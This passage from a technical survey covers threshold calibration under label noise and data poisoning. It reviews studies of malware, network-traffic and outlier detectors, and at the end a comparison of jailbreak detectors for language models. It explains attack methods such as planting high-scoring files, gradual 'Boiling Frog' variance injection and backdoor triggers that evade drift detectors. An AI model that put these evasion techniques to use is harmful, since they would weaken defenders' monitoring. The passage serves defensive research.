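| Random forest | 0% | 8.0% | 15.2% | 12.0% |

The original algorithm almost never exceeded the limit, although its tolerance allowed this in one run out of ten. The corrected version used most of that tolerance and missed between a sixth and a quarter less spam, apart from slightly more for linear discriminant analysis.

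The correction is safe only if the operator does not overestimate the share of wrong labels. When Yao and colleagues assumed 7% wrong labels instead of the true 5%, between 22% and 24% of the email runs exceeded the false-positive limit. In a simulation with the same error, the share of runs over the limit rose from 14% with 200 training examples per class to 46% with 2,000, because a larger sample shrinks the margin for random error but does not correct the assumed rate. Even when the estimates were correct on average, about 20% of runs exceeded the limit. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend a deliberately low estimate, although this recovers only part of the lost detection.

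This condition is hard to meet at the false-positive budgets used for malware. If the detection rate is high, overestimating the contamination by 0.1 percentage points can shift the correction by almost all of a 0.1% budget. The noise model is also doubtful here, because malware that every antivirus product missed is unlikely to be typical of all malware. An attacker who plants only high-scoring files violates its assumptions. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) also attributes the excess caution to the original algorithm controlling the error only on the mislabelled class.

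### Experiments with contaminated reference sets

Similar results come from conformal outlier detection, which looks for unusual items by comparing them with a reference set of normal ones. For each new item, it computes a p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the new score) / (*n* + 1).

Conformal outlier detection flags an item if its p-value, *p*, is at most α. This sets the threshold at the *k*-th largest of the *n* reference scores, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) studied the effect of unnoticed outliers in the reference set. They assume that the normal items are independent draws from one population and the outliers from another.

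A proven upper limit on the FPR agrees with the formula above for large sets. The FPR stays at or below α as long as more than a share α of the outliers exceed the threshold. This is a weak requirement for a useful detector, but it can fail if an attacker supplies outliers that score low. Even then, for malware at a 0.1% budget, such outliers can raise the FPR only to α/(1 − ε).

Bashari and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets, three tabular and six image, and repeated each test on 100 random splits. In one image test, the normal items were small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the outliers were pictures of textures. The reference set had 3,000 images and the target FPR was 1%. The table gives the results for the contaminated set, followed by the detection rate with all outliers removed from it.

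| Outliers in the reference set | FPR | TPR | TPR with outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 19% | 23% |
| 3% | 0.6% | 16% | 23% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 12% | 22% |

Removing the outliers from the reference set restored the detection rate to 22% or 23% each time, even though the training data still contained the same share of them. Most of the loss therefore came from the threshold, not the model. The formula predicts FPRs of 0.81%, 0.54% and 0.41% from the measured detection rates, close to the observed values. It fits less well when the outliers are pictures of house numbers, predicting 0.33% at the highest contamination compared with a measured rate of 0.2%.

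A stricter target made the loss worse. Averaged over the six image datasets with 5% contamination, a clean reference set would have detected 1.96 times as many outliers as the contaminated one at a 1% target, but only 1.45 times as many at 3%. None of the nine datasets consists of malware files, and results at these targets are a poor guide to the size of the loss at 0.1%. Contamination should still reduce detection if the undetected malware scores high.

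### Cleaning the set without lowering the threshold too far

Deleting the most suspicious files to repair a contaminated reference set can also delete the benign files that should set the threshold. Bashari and colleagues tested this repair by removing as many top-scoring items as there were outliers in the reference set. With a target FPR of 1%, the average FPR across the image datasets rose to 1.7% at 1% contamination, 2.7% at 3%, and 3.6% at 5%. Detection also rose, largely because the threshold was far too loose.

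In their alternative, Label-Trim, a person checks the *m* highest-scoring items and removes only the outliers. They proved that if *m* is at most α(*n* + 1) and any outliers left in the set tend to score high, the FPR is at most α + 1/(*n*₀ + 1), where *n* is the number of calibration items and *n*₀ is the number of normal ones. With 100,000 calibration files and α = 0.1%, an analyst can check up to 100 files, and the extra term is about 0.001 percentage points.

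In the texture test, checking 50 images restored detection to 23% at 1% and 3% contamination, and to 21% at 5%, while the FPR stayed at or below the 1% target. The theorem covers only 30 checks for a set of that size, so the method worked somewhat beyond its proven range. It also assumes the person labels each item correctly, which is harder for malware that dozens of antivirus products have missed.

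Putting the same effort into building a small clean set worked much less well. When Bashari and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen images and kept only the normal ones, the method detected nothing at a target false-positive rate of 1%. With 50 reference items, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so the method could not flag any image. For a target of 0.1%, a clean set needs at least 999 files before the method can flag anything.

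Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, gives conditions for automatic deletion to work. Wang considers a filter that keeps a share *p*_c of the clean items and *p*_d of the wrong ones. The contamination left afterwards is

ε*p*_d / ((1 − ε)*p*_c + ε*p*_d).

If the filter keeps wrong and benign files at the same rate, the contamination does not change. Even a filter that removes most of the wrong files can distort the sample of benign ones. Wang shows that this distortion depends on the covariance, among benign files, between passing the filter and having a low score. A good filter should therefore remove wrong files and keep benign ones without favouring those that the detector scores low.

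Suppose that 0.1% of a calibration set is high-scoring malware, and a filter removes 90% of it along with 0.1% of the benign files. If the filter removes benign files at random, a threshold set for a 0.1% budget has an FPR of about 0.09%, close to the target. If it removes the highest-scoring benign files, the FPR is about 0.19%. In both cases, the filter removes the same number of files and leaves 0.01% contamination.

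Wang's analysis allows any kind of contamination, but assumes that nobody chose the contaminating files with knowledge of the filter or the calibration sample. Wang contrasts it with a method by Clarkson and colleagues that raises the threshold enough to protect against any contamination. That method would suit an operator who fears extra false alarms, but it would miss even more malware if undetected malware had already pushed the threshold up. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keeps every item and adjusts the quantile for an estimated share of wrong ones.

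### Deliberate changes to the calibration set

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, allow for an attacker who knows exactly how the operator sets the threshold. They limit only the number of items the attacker can add, delete or relabel. They study image classifiers that use a threshold from a calibration set to return a set of plausible labels for each image. The attack succeeds if the changes add a label to a particular image's label set or remove one from that set.

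Their defence splits the calibration set into groups by each item's content, computes a threshold for each group, and combines the verdicts by vote. One added or deleted item can then affect only one group. They prove that a limited number of alterations will not change a verdict, and they report that the label sets remained useful in image classification tests.

However, splitting does not make a very strict threshold harder to take over. With ten groups of 10,000 benign files each and a 0.1% budget, about ten files would set each group's threshold, so 100 high-scoring planted files could still control all ten thresholds. Under Scholten and Günnemann's voting rule, a "benign" verdict would need nine of the ten votes, so 90 files would be enough if the attacker could steer them into nine groups. The rule derives the number of votes from a binomial distribution, which treats the votes as independent.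 Thresholds applied to the same file would tend to agree, so an operator who adapted the method to malware would need to measure the combined FPR on fresh benign files.

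## Thresholds in detectors that keep learning from incoming data

Some detectors update themselves from the data they monitor. They pass or flag each new item and learn what is normal from the items they pass. In some systems, these items also determine the next threshold. A mistake in one round therefore changes the data for the next, and small mistakes can add up.

This can happen without an attacker. Suppose a vendor recomputes a threshold every week for a false-positive budget α of 0.1%, using only files that the detector passed the week before. The model and the population of benign files stay the same. In the first week, the threshold flags the highest-scoring 0.1% of benign files, so those files are missing from the next calibration set. The new threshold flags 0.1% of what remains as well as everything the old one flagged. After *m* updates,

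FPR = 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ⁺¹.

After nine updates, the false-positive rate is almost 1%, about ten times the 0.1% target. If analysts check the flagged files and return the benign ones to the calibration set, the rate stays at 0.1%.

A detector that learns only from items it has passed also restricts attackers. High-scoring files planted in a calibration set can determine the threshold, but this detector would flag them and leave them out. An attacker has to supply items that pass the detector but still change the model. The most detailed measurements of this problem come from network traffic, image and text data, not malware.

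### A detector that follows its traffic

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that looks for attacks in web requests. It represents each request as a point whose coordinates record the request's short byte sequences. The centre *c* is the average of *n* normal points. A request's score is its distance from *c*, and the detector flags the request if that score exceeds the threshold, a radius *r*.

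When the detector accepts a new request *x*, it discards an old one and updates the centre:

new *c* = *c* + (*x* − discarded point) / *n*.

The detector can discard the oldest point, a random point or the point nearest to *x*, or it can subtract the current average instead of a stored point.

The radius stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov explain in their 2012 journal version that operators usually adjust it by hand after looking at false alarms, and that a rule for updating it would let attackers poison the radius too. The radius is therefore a carried-over threshold, and poisoning works by changing the distances the detector compares with it.

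In their experiments, Kloft and Laskov set the radius for an FPR of 0.1%. They had 2,950 normal requests, so a radius that met this target on the whole collection would leave only about three of them outside.

An accepted request lies at most *r* from the centre, so under the averaging rule it can move the centre by at most *r*/*n*. An attacker who controlled all the traffic could move it by *i*/*n* radii with *i* requests. If the detector never discarded anything, each new request would count for less than the one before, and the shift would be at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*) radii. Moving the centre by five radii would take 5*n* requests with discarding and about 147*n* without it. However, a detector that discards nothing adapts very slowly to real changes in traffic.

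Discarding points makes much less difference over short distances. Kloft and Laskov collected 69 attacks of 20 types, and the typical attack of each type lay 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary. Moving the centre by 0.18 radii takes 0.18*n* requests with discarding and 0.20*n* without. In tests on a detector that was trained on 250 requests and discarded the nearest point each time, an attacker with full control never had to replace more than 35% of the original points.

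### Limiting the damage with a false-positive cap

Most attackers control only a share ν of the traffic, and the rest pulls the centre back. Let *D* be the expected displacement of the centre, measured in radii. If the detector accepts every normal request, the expected change in *D* with each new request is

(ν − (1 − ν)*D*) / *n*.

The first term is the attacker's push, and the second is the pull of normal traffic, which grows as the centre moves away. They balance when *D* = ν/(1 − ν). An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. To reach a displacement *D*, the attacker needs at least *D*/(1 + *D*) of the traffic, which is between 5.5% and 15.2% for the 20 types of attack.

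In practice, a displaced centre leaves some normal requests outside the radius. The detector flags them, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the attacker makes faster progress. These requests are false positives, which gives the operator a warning. Kloft and Laskov propose capping the FPR at α. If it rises above the cap, the detector returns to an earlier safe state and temporarily stops updating. They prove that the expected displacement then satisfies

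*D* ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

The table gives this limit, in radii, for several caps.

| Attacker's share of traffic | Limit if no normal requests are flagged | FPR capped at 0.5% | FPR capped at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.108 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.170 |
| 15% | 0.176 | 0.182 | 0.238 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.256 | 0.316 |

A strict cap leaves the defender only slightly worse off than in the ideal case, but a loose one helps the attacker much more. An attacker controlling 10% of the traffic could reach at most five of the 20 attack types under a 0.5% cap, and up to 14 under a 5% cap.

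To find a practical cap, Kloft and Laskov simulated attacks on a detector with an initial FPR of about 0.1%. They tracked the FPR on 500 held-out requests over 10,000 updates and settled on a cap of 0.5%, which they considered high enough that minor attacks would not disturb an administrator. The measurement is coarse because, with 500 requests, the third false alarm exceeds the cap and stops the updates. At a true FPR of 0.1%, three or more false alarms would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time.

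Kloft and Laskov then simulated one attack that required a displacement of 0.18 radii. It failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%, close to the predicted minimum of 15.2%. A 0.5% cap lowers the theoretical minimum only slightly, to 14.8%. The cap therefore limits an attacker to roughly what their share of traffic allows, but it does not stop one with a large enough share. Kloft and Laskov argue that gaining such a share on a busy website would take a great deal of resources. It would take fewer on a quiet website.

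An operator also has to measure the FPR before new data can harm the detector. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing incoming traffic, for example for 24 hours, and updating the detector only once there is enough to estimate the rate reliably. If the operator estimates the rate as the share of requests flagged, the attacker's accepted requests lower the estimate. If 15% of the stored traffic comes from the attacker, a true FPR of 0.5% would be measured as about 0.43%.

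### When the threshold is retrained too

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examines a detector that recomputes both its model and its threshold. The detector monitors traffic volumes on the links of a large network for sudden floods, such as those in denial-of-service attacks. Its model uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the volumes vary most. In the network studied, four directions captured most of the variation.

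The detector treats variation along these directions as normal. Its score is the squared size of the residual, the part of a measurement that these directions do not explain. The earlier sections set the threshold by ranking held-out scores, but here it comes from a formula. The formula assumes that residuals follow a bell curve and estimates the score that only a chosen share of normal measurements should exceed.

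Rubinstein and colleagues describe a PCA-based detector that retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding any anomalies it found. An attacker who plans to flood a route can add irregular traffic to it during the training week. This raises the variance on that route and shifts the principal components towards it. The later flood then looks more like ordinary variation and leaves a smaller residual.

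The detector also computes its threshold from the poisoned traffic. Any extra variance that the main directions do not absorb stays in the residuals and can raise the threshold. A flood can therefore escape detection because its score fell, the threshold rose, or both.

The same group had already measured such misses in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008). They used traffic measured every five minutes on Abilene, a research network with 12 sites. After training on clean traffic, the detector missed 4% of floods. An attacker who knew the traffic level at the entry point could raise the miss rate to 8% by adding an average of 4% more traffic along the route, and to 24% by adding 10%.

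Spreading the attack over several weeks, a method Rubinstein and colleagues call "Boiling Frog", was more effective. When the added traffic increased by 5% of the volume from week to week for three weeks, the flood had a 50% chance of escaping detection. Each week's model learns from the slightly altered traffic of the week before, so the next increase is less conspicuous. Comparing each new model with the original clean one would measure the full change, which a check of only consecutive weeks could miss.

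The 2008 paper reports no FPRs beside these misses, so it is unclear how many floods the detector would have caught at a fixed FPR. The results do show that retraining can preserve and worsen a temporary error that an operator might expect it to correct.

### A robust model with its own threshold

In the 2009 paper, Rubinstein and colleagues replaced both parts of the detector. Standard PCA maximises variance, which squares each deviation and so gives a few extreme measurements a large influence. Their version uses the PCA-GRID algorithm to maximise the median absolute deviation instead, which is the median distance of the measurements from their own median. Making an extreme value more extreme does not change this median distance.

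They also replaced the bell curve in the threshold formula with a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails, because the residuals contained more large values than a bell curve predicts. The choice matters when the false-positive budget is strict. If errors have a standard deviation of 1, the one-sided threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate is 3.09 under a bell curve and 4.39 under a Laplace distribution. If the errors follow the Laplace distribution, the lower threshold flags 0.63% of normal measurements, more than six times the intended rate.

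Rubinstein and colleagues named the combination ANTIDOTE. They report that it performed about as well as ordinary PCA on clean traffic and much better on poisoned traffic. Moderate amounts of added traffic brought the ordinary PCA detector close to random guessing. The comparison tests the new model and threshold together, so the threshold's own contribution is unclear.

A longer-tailed formula is not a general defence against poisoning, because it still uses a residual scale estimated from the data, and an attacker who can change that estimate can move the threshold. The formula also raises the threshold on clean data, which lowers detection if the bell curve was already accurate.

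### Wrong admissions that lead to more

A detector can also poison itself with normal data. In a July 2026 preprint, Balachandran studied detectors that look for out-of-distribution items, meaning items unlike the model's training data. Some of these detectors keep a memory bank of suspected outliers. They add the most unusual-looking items from each new batch to the bank and score later items partly by their resemblance to those already in it.

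This works badly when real outliers are rare and arrive in bursts. Many batches then contain no outliers, but the detector still adds the most unusual items to the bank, all of them normal. Similar normal items then receive higher scores and are more likely to enter the bank in later batches. In a malware detector, the scores of some benign files would similarly rise, causing more false alarms unless the operator raised the threshold.

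Balachandran describes the process with one number, the impurity ρ, which is the share of items in the bank that the detector admitted wrongly. The probability that the next admitted item is also wrong depends on the current impurity. In the experiments, the relationship was very close to a straight line:

probability of a wrong admission = *a* + *b*ρ.

Here *a* is the probability of a wrong admission when the bank is clean, and *b* measures the feedback. If the impurity rises by ten percentage points, the probability of a wrong admission rises by 10*b* points. Balachandran calls *b* a reproduction number, by analogy with the number of new infections that each case of a disease causes.

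The impurity stops changing when new admissions are wrong exactly as often as the items already in the bank. Setting ρ = *a* + *b*ρ gives

ρ = *a* / (1 − *b*).

If *b* is 1 or more, wrong items eventually fill the bank. If *b* is below 1, the impurity settles at the value above, which Balachandran calls benign, but it can still be high. With *a* = 4.5%, the impurity settles at 9% when *b* is 0.5, at 45% when *b* is 0.9 and at 90% when *b* is 0.95. The measured *b* was about 0.95, and the banks did end up more than 90% wrong. When *b* is near 1, a small change in it changes the impurity more than it would in a system with weak feedback, and staying just below 1 offers little protection.

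### Collapse in 96 settings

Balachandran tested 96 combinations of model and data, covering images, text and documents, with true outliers making up between 1% and 50% of the stream. When outliers came in bursts and made up no more than 10% of the stream, updating the detector lowered its AUC by an average of 0.163 compared with leaving it fixed. At 1%, updating lowered the AUC in all 96 settings, by up to 0.41. The predicted point of collapse matched the observed one in every setting.

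Repeating the experiment with new random seeds gave a smaller average loss of 0.114. A different detector, which stores normal-looking items instead of suspected outliers, lost 0.026 in the main experiment and 0.028 in the repeat. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on what the detector stores.

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, breaks the loop by controlling which items enter the bank. It compares each new item with a fixed reserve of normal items that incoming data cannot change. It then computes an e-value for the item, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 for normal items. By Markov's inequality, a normal item has at most a 10% chance of an e-value of 10 or more. In these tests, an item needed an e-value of at least 10 to enter the bank, and often more, because WARDEN also controls the expected share of wrong admissions in each batch.

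The contents of the bank no longer affect what enters it, so past mistakes do not make new ones more likely. Balachandran proves that this holds even if an attacker chooses the outliers in response to the detector's behaviour. Across 4,800 runs, the impurity never exceeded 11.1%, and the average FPR was 5.6% against a target of 10%.

WARDEN ranks items by the original model's score, so it has the same AUC as the detector without updates and is no better at finding outliers. Storing thousands of correctly identified normal items also changed the AUC by less than 0.005 in these tests. An operator could get the same ranking and avoid the risk of collapse by turning off the updates.

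The threshold can still become inaccurate when updates are turned off. A threshold set once on the training data averaged an FPR of 19.4% against a target of 10% because the normal data had changed. The threshold may need updating even when the model does not, and the corrected quantile from the previous section addresses this threshold drift.

The preprint has a single author, an independent researcher, and includes no malware data. Balachandran suggests that the theory could apply to intrusion detection, but says that anyone using it in a new field must first measure the feedback there. The 10% target is a hundred times looser than a typical malware budget of 0.1%. The experiments are good evidence that this type of memory bank can fail, but they do not give a value of *b* for a malware detector.

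### Choosing malware samples for retraining

Malware vendors can use a separate drift detector to select files for retraining. It selects files that differ from the training data, on the assumption that the malware classifier is most likely to misclassify them. Analysts label these files and add them to the training set. The feedback is weaker than in a fully automatic system because people check the labels, but the drift detector still determines which files they review.

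*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested attacks on a classifier combined with a drift detector, using Windows files from BODMAS and Android apps from AndroZoo. In most experiments, analysts could inspect the 500 files with the highest drift, about 8% of the new Windows files or 12% of the new Android apps. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled a malicious file benign and the drift detector left it out of the 500.

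The limit of 500 works like a threshold set by rank. The score a file needs depends on the other files in the batch, so the same malicious file could reach the analysts in a quiet month but not in a month with a lot of unfamiliar software.

They tested two drift detectors. CADE uses a neural network to compress each file's features so that files of the same class lie close together. It then compares a file's distance from the centre of each class with the typical distance for that class, much as the web-request detector compares distance with a radius. Transcendent uses conformal p-values, which here rank a file by its distance from the boundary between benign and malicious files.

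The attacker knew 10% of the victim's training data, trained substitute models on it, and could only increase feature values. For Windows files, the attacker could change 17 of the 2,381 features without breaking the program. Yang, Lie and Papernot first altered malware without poisoning the training data. Against the classifier alone, the changes let 77.7% of Windows malware evade detection at the smallest limit tested and all of it at the two largest.

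Adding CADE changed this pattern. Beyond a certain size, larger changes to the malware made the combined attack less successful, because the altered files looked unlike anything in the training data and CADE sent them to the analysts. Transcendent was less sensitive to such differences, because it treats a file far inside the benign side of the boundary as familiar, even if it is very unusual.

Yang, Lie and Papernot then poisoned both the classifier and the drift detector through retraining. They put a clean-label backdoor trigger in benign files and tested whether malware with the same trigger could get past both. Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful. CADE's network has to preserve enough detail to reconstruct each file, and there was too little room near the benign centre to represent many different poisoned files, so the network placed files with the trigger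 further away, where they looked more suspicious. The effect was strongest for Android apps, which had far more features, and also appeared when Transcendent used the same type of network.

A drift detector can therefore catch some attacks that fool the classifier, but how well it protects depends on how it measures drift. The experiments covered one round of retraining in which every added file was poisoned, so they do not show whether the effect would grow or fade over repeated updates that mix ordinary and poisoned files. Like most of the earlier poisoning studies, they also set no limit on the false-positive rate. A classifier held to a 0.1% FPR could miss more altered malware, which the drift detector would then have to catch.

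## What ROC curves and AUC leave out

The ROC curve of a poisoned detector can nearly match that of a clean detector even when the poisoned one misses most malware in deployment. This can happen in three ways. Poisoning may shift the scores but keep their order, so malware that once scored above the old threshold now falls below it. It may raise the scores of a few benign files above those of most malware, which changes only a small part of the curve. Or it may affect only the calibration files, which are not used to draw the curve.

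### Scores that change but keep their order

A ROC curve plots detection rate against false-positive rate but doesn't show the thresholds that produce them. Suppose retraining replaces every score *s* with *g*(*s*), where *g* is a strictly increasing function. Because *g* preserves the order of the scores, the threshold *g*(*t*) now flags exactly the files that *t* used to flag, so the curve and the AUC stay the same. But an operator who keeps the threshold at *t* moves to another point on that curve. In the normal-distribution example, lowering every score by 1 cut the detection rate at the old threshold from 82% to 46%, while the AUC stayed at 0.9977.

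Random labelling errors have this effect on an ideal model. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, studied training data in which a share *a* of the examples labelled "malicious" are benign and a share *b* of those labelled "benign" are malicious, with the wrong examples otherwise typical of their true class. If *L* is a file's likelihood ratio, their result for the odds that an ideal model assigns to it can be written as

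odds = (malicious labels per benign label) × ((1 − *a*)*L* + *a*) / (*bL* + 1 − *b*).

As long as *a* + *b* is below 1, these odds rise with *L*, so the files keep their order. But the scale changes most at the top, where strict thresholds lie. With equal numbers of the two labels, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1%, the odds stay below 100, so no file scores above 0.990. The old threshold of 0.995 would then flag nothing, and it would have to drop to about 0.985 to flag the same files as before.

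This invariance depends on the errors being random within each class. In a later paper, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let the chance of a wrong label vary from file to file. If a file has probability *p* of being malicious and its label is flipped with probability *f*, the ideal model learns

*p*′ = *p* + *f*(1 − 2*p*).

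If a file has a 0.995 probability of being labeled malware, flipping its label 5% of the time lowers that probability to 0.9455, below that of a file at 0.98 whose label is never flipped. Both stay above 0.5, so a classifier with that threshold gives the same verdicts and its accuracy doesn't change. At a stricter threshold, no single correction works for every file, because the right adjustment depends on each file's flip rate.

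Menon and colleagues proved that the ranking survives when errors are most common among ambiguous files, under some further conditions. Honest human labelling could plausibly meet these conditions, but an attacker who chooses which files to mislabel has no reason to. These results also assume unlimited training data. With limited data, wrong labels can still affect what a model learns, as *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) notes for models trained to maximise AUC.

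### How little of the area lies below 0.1%

The part of the ROC curve below an FPR of 0.1% is 0.001 wide and at most 1 high, so it contributes at most 0.001 to the AUC. If a detector with an AUC of 0.998 detected nothing in that range but kept the rest of its curve, its AUC would still be at least 0.997.

The normal-distribution example allows an exact calculation. The difference between a random malicious score and a random benign one has mean 4 and standard deviation √2, so the clean AUC is

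Φ(4/√2) = 0.9977,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Now move 0.5% of benign files to a mean score of 6. A malicious file outscores one of these with probability Φ(−2/√2), or 7.9%, and the AUC becomes

0.995 × 0.9977 + 0.005 × 0.079 = 0.9931.

The AUC has fallen by less than half a percentage point, while the TPR at a recomputed threshold has fallen from 82% to 0.2%.

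Raising the scores of a share *q* of benign files can lower the AUC by at most *q*. If that share exceeds the false-positive budget and those files outscore all the malware, no malware is detected at the recomputed threshold. At a budget of 0.1%, detection can therefore fall to zero while the AUC drops by little more than 0.001.

The drop is easy to measure. With 10,000 benign and 10,000 malicious test files, sampling error in this example is about 0.0004 in either direction, a tenth of the drop. The danger is that a researcher will measure it correctly but dismiss it as trivial.

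### Near-perfect AUCs with very different detection rates

AUC and the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate can diverge widely even when a detector hasn't been poisoned. In *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells*, Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) trained detectors to recognise Linux commands that give an intruder remote control of a machine through legitimate tools already installed on it. They collected ordinary commands from a company network of about 50,000 machines and used the QuasarNix framework to generate malicious ones from templates. The test set had about 235,000 commands of each kind.

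| Model | AUC | F1 score | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 100.00% | 99.98% | 99.94% |
| Convolutional neural network | 100.00% | 97.29% | 99.59% |
| Random forest | 100.00% | 98.45% | 84.07% |
| Neural network with token embeddings | 100.00% | 95.01% | 64.07% |
| Transformer with attention pooling | 99.99% | 97.50% | 0.00% |

A model can have an AUC of 99.99% and detect nothing at an FPR of 0.001%, which allows two false alarms among 235,000 ordinary commands. If about 24 of those commands scored above every malicious one and the rest scored below every malicious one, the AUC would be 99.99%, but detecting any malicious command would mean accepting about 24 false alarms. With 11 such high-scoring ordinary commands, the AUC would still round to 100.00%. The F1 score is no better a guide here, since the transformer's is slightly higher than that of the convolutional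 network, which detected almost everything.

The detection rates themselves are fragile because each depends on two or three ordinary commands. The test set yields far fewer expected false alarms than the 100 that Nguyen and colleagues recommend. Trizna and colleagues also give detection rates at 0.0001% FPR, where fewer than one false alarm would be expected, so those figures can only describe thresholds with no false alarms on this sample. Some of the gaps in the table might shrink or reverse on another day's commands, and the AUCs would not show that either.

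Nguyen and colleagues averaged the outputs of several versions of the same model on malware files and measured the improvement by both the full AUC and the area below 0.1% FPR. The table shows the second area divided by its maximum, which gives the average TPR over that range of FPRs. The maximum is taken as 0.1 because their figures appear to be in percentage units.

| Dataset and model | AUC, single model | AUC, averaged models | Average TPR below 0.1% FPR, single | Average TPR below 0.1% FPR, averaged |
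|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER2018, MalConv | 97.05% | 97.47% | 32.9% | 40.8% |
| EMBER2018, logistic regression | 97.32% | 98.15% | 0% | 0% |
| EMBER2018, LightGBM | 98.55% | 98.62% | 54.3% | 60.5% |
| SOREL-20M, neural network | 99.75% | 99.83% | 89.9% | 92.7% |
| SOREL-20M, LightGBM | 98.05% | 98.41% | 36.4% | 44.6% |

The median relative gain was 0.4% in the full AUC but 11% in the area under the curve below 0.1% FPR. Logistic regression had a higher AUC than MalConv on EMBER2018, but it was useless at strict false-positive limits, where MalConv caught a third or more of the malware.

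None of these models was poisoned, so the results don't show how often poisoning causes such a gap. But ordinary differences in AUC can be about as large as the drop in the normal-distribution example. Averaging the LightGBM models on SOREL-20M raised the AUC by 0.0036, while the poisoning in the example lowered it by 0.0046.

### When only the calibration set is contaminated

Contaminating the calibration files does not change the ROC curve on clean test files at any FPR. With 99 high-scoring files planted among 100,000 calibration files, the AUC in the example is still 0.9977, and the curve still has a TPR of 82% at an FPR of 0.1%. But the operator's threshold now gives an FPR of 0.001% and a TPR of 40%. Replacing AUC with the test curve's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% would not reveal the problem, because reading that point off the curve amounts to choosing a new threshold from the clean test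 files.

The curve does change if the test files come from the same contaminated source. Menon and colleagues showed in the 2015 paper that, with the same error shares *a* and *b* in the test labels,

measured AUC = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true AUC + (*a* + *b*)/2.

If 0.2% of the files labelled "benign" are typical malware, the measured AUC in the example falls from 0.9977 to 0.9967. The measured TPR at an apparent 0.1% FPR falls to 49%, which is also the actual TPR at the operator's contaminated threshold. The measured detection rate is therefore correct, but a developer might blame the model and retrain it when the mislabelled files caused the drop.

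The effect of wrong test labels can also be mistaken for the effect of poisoning. If 1% of the files under each label are wrong, the measured AUC in the example drops to 0.988. This drop is twice the one caused by moving 0.5% of benign files, even though the model has not changed. A study that compares clean and poisoned models should therefore test both on the same files with the same labels.

### Close curves read as robustness

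In *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) used ROC curves to judge how well eight kinds of model resisted poisoning. Their dataset contained 216,352 Windows files, each described by 54 features. They trained each model on clean data, then retrained it after flipping the labels of a random 10%, and later 20%, of the files in each class. They plotted each model's three ROC curves together and took a small distance between them as proof of robustness. By this standard, random forests, logistic regression, nearest-neighbour classifiers and multi-layer neural networks were robust.

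Their own accuracy figures, measured on test files that they say they did not poison, point the other way for three of the four.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.65% | 80.13% | 72.80% |
| Logistic regression | 92.33% | 83.26% | 77.58% |
| Nearest neighbours | 97.42% | 86.59% | 82.15% |
| Multi-layer neural network | 71.93% | 83.33% | 76.85% |

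The scores may have changed while mostly keeping their order, which can change accuracy at a fixed threshold but has little effect on the ROC curve. This can't fully explain the result, because Aryal and colleagues flipped labels at the same rate in both classes. Menon and colleagues note in the 2015 paper that, for an ideal model, such flipping leaves 0.5 as the best threshold for accuracy. Either the models learned imperfectly from the noisy labels, or something else differed between the runs.

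The neural network's accuracy rose by 11 points when a tenth of its labels were wrong, which is the best reason to suspect large differences between runs. The clean version was also barely useful, since about 65% of the files are malicious and flagging every file would have been right that often. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge severe overfitting in several clean models. Without repeated clean runs, nobody can tell how much of any change in the table is due to poisoning.

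The plots also can't show what happens at a strict FPR limit, because on a linear axis 10 centimetres wide, an FPR of 0.1% is a tenth of a millimetre from the left edge. The test set should have contained about 11,300 benign files. That is enough to compare detection at 1% FPR, where about 113 of them would set the threshold, but at 0.1% only about 11 would. Aryal and colleagues don't report detection at either rate, so their study doesn't show whether the four models they call robust would keep their detection rates at an FPR that an operator could accept.

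### AUC compared with results at 1% and 5%

In *Beyond AUROC* (AUROC is another name for AUC), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) directly compared detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse. They tested the detectors on 12 families of jailbreak and four language models, setting thresholds on benign prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, compares the language model's internal response to a prompt with its responses to 1,600 reference prompts. Another, a linear probe, applies logistic regression to the model's internal signals. A third, a perplexity filter, measures how improbable the prompt's wording is.

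| Language model | Detector | AUC | TPR, 1% budget | TPR, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | MTK | 0.935 | 12.5% | 57.0% |
| Llama-2 | Perplexity filter | 0.574 | 17.1% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3 | MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3 | Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |

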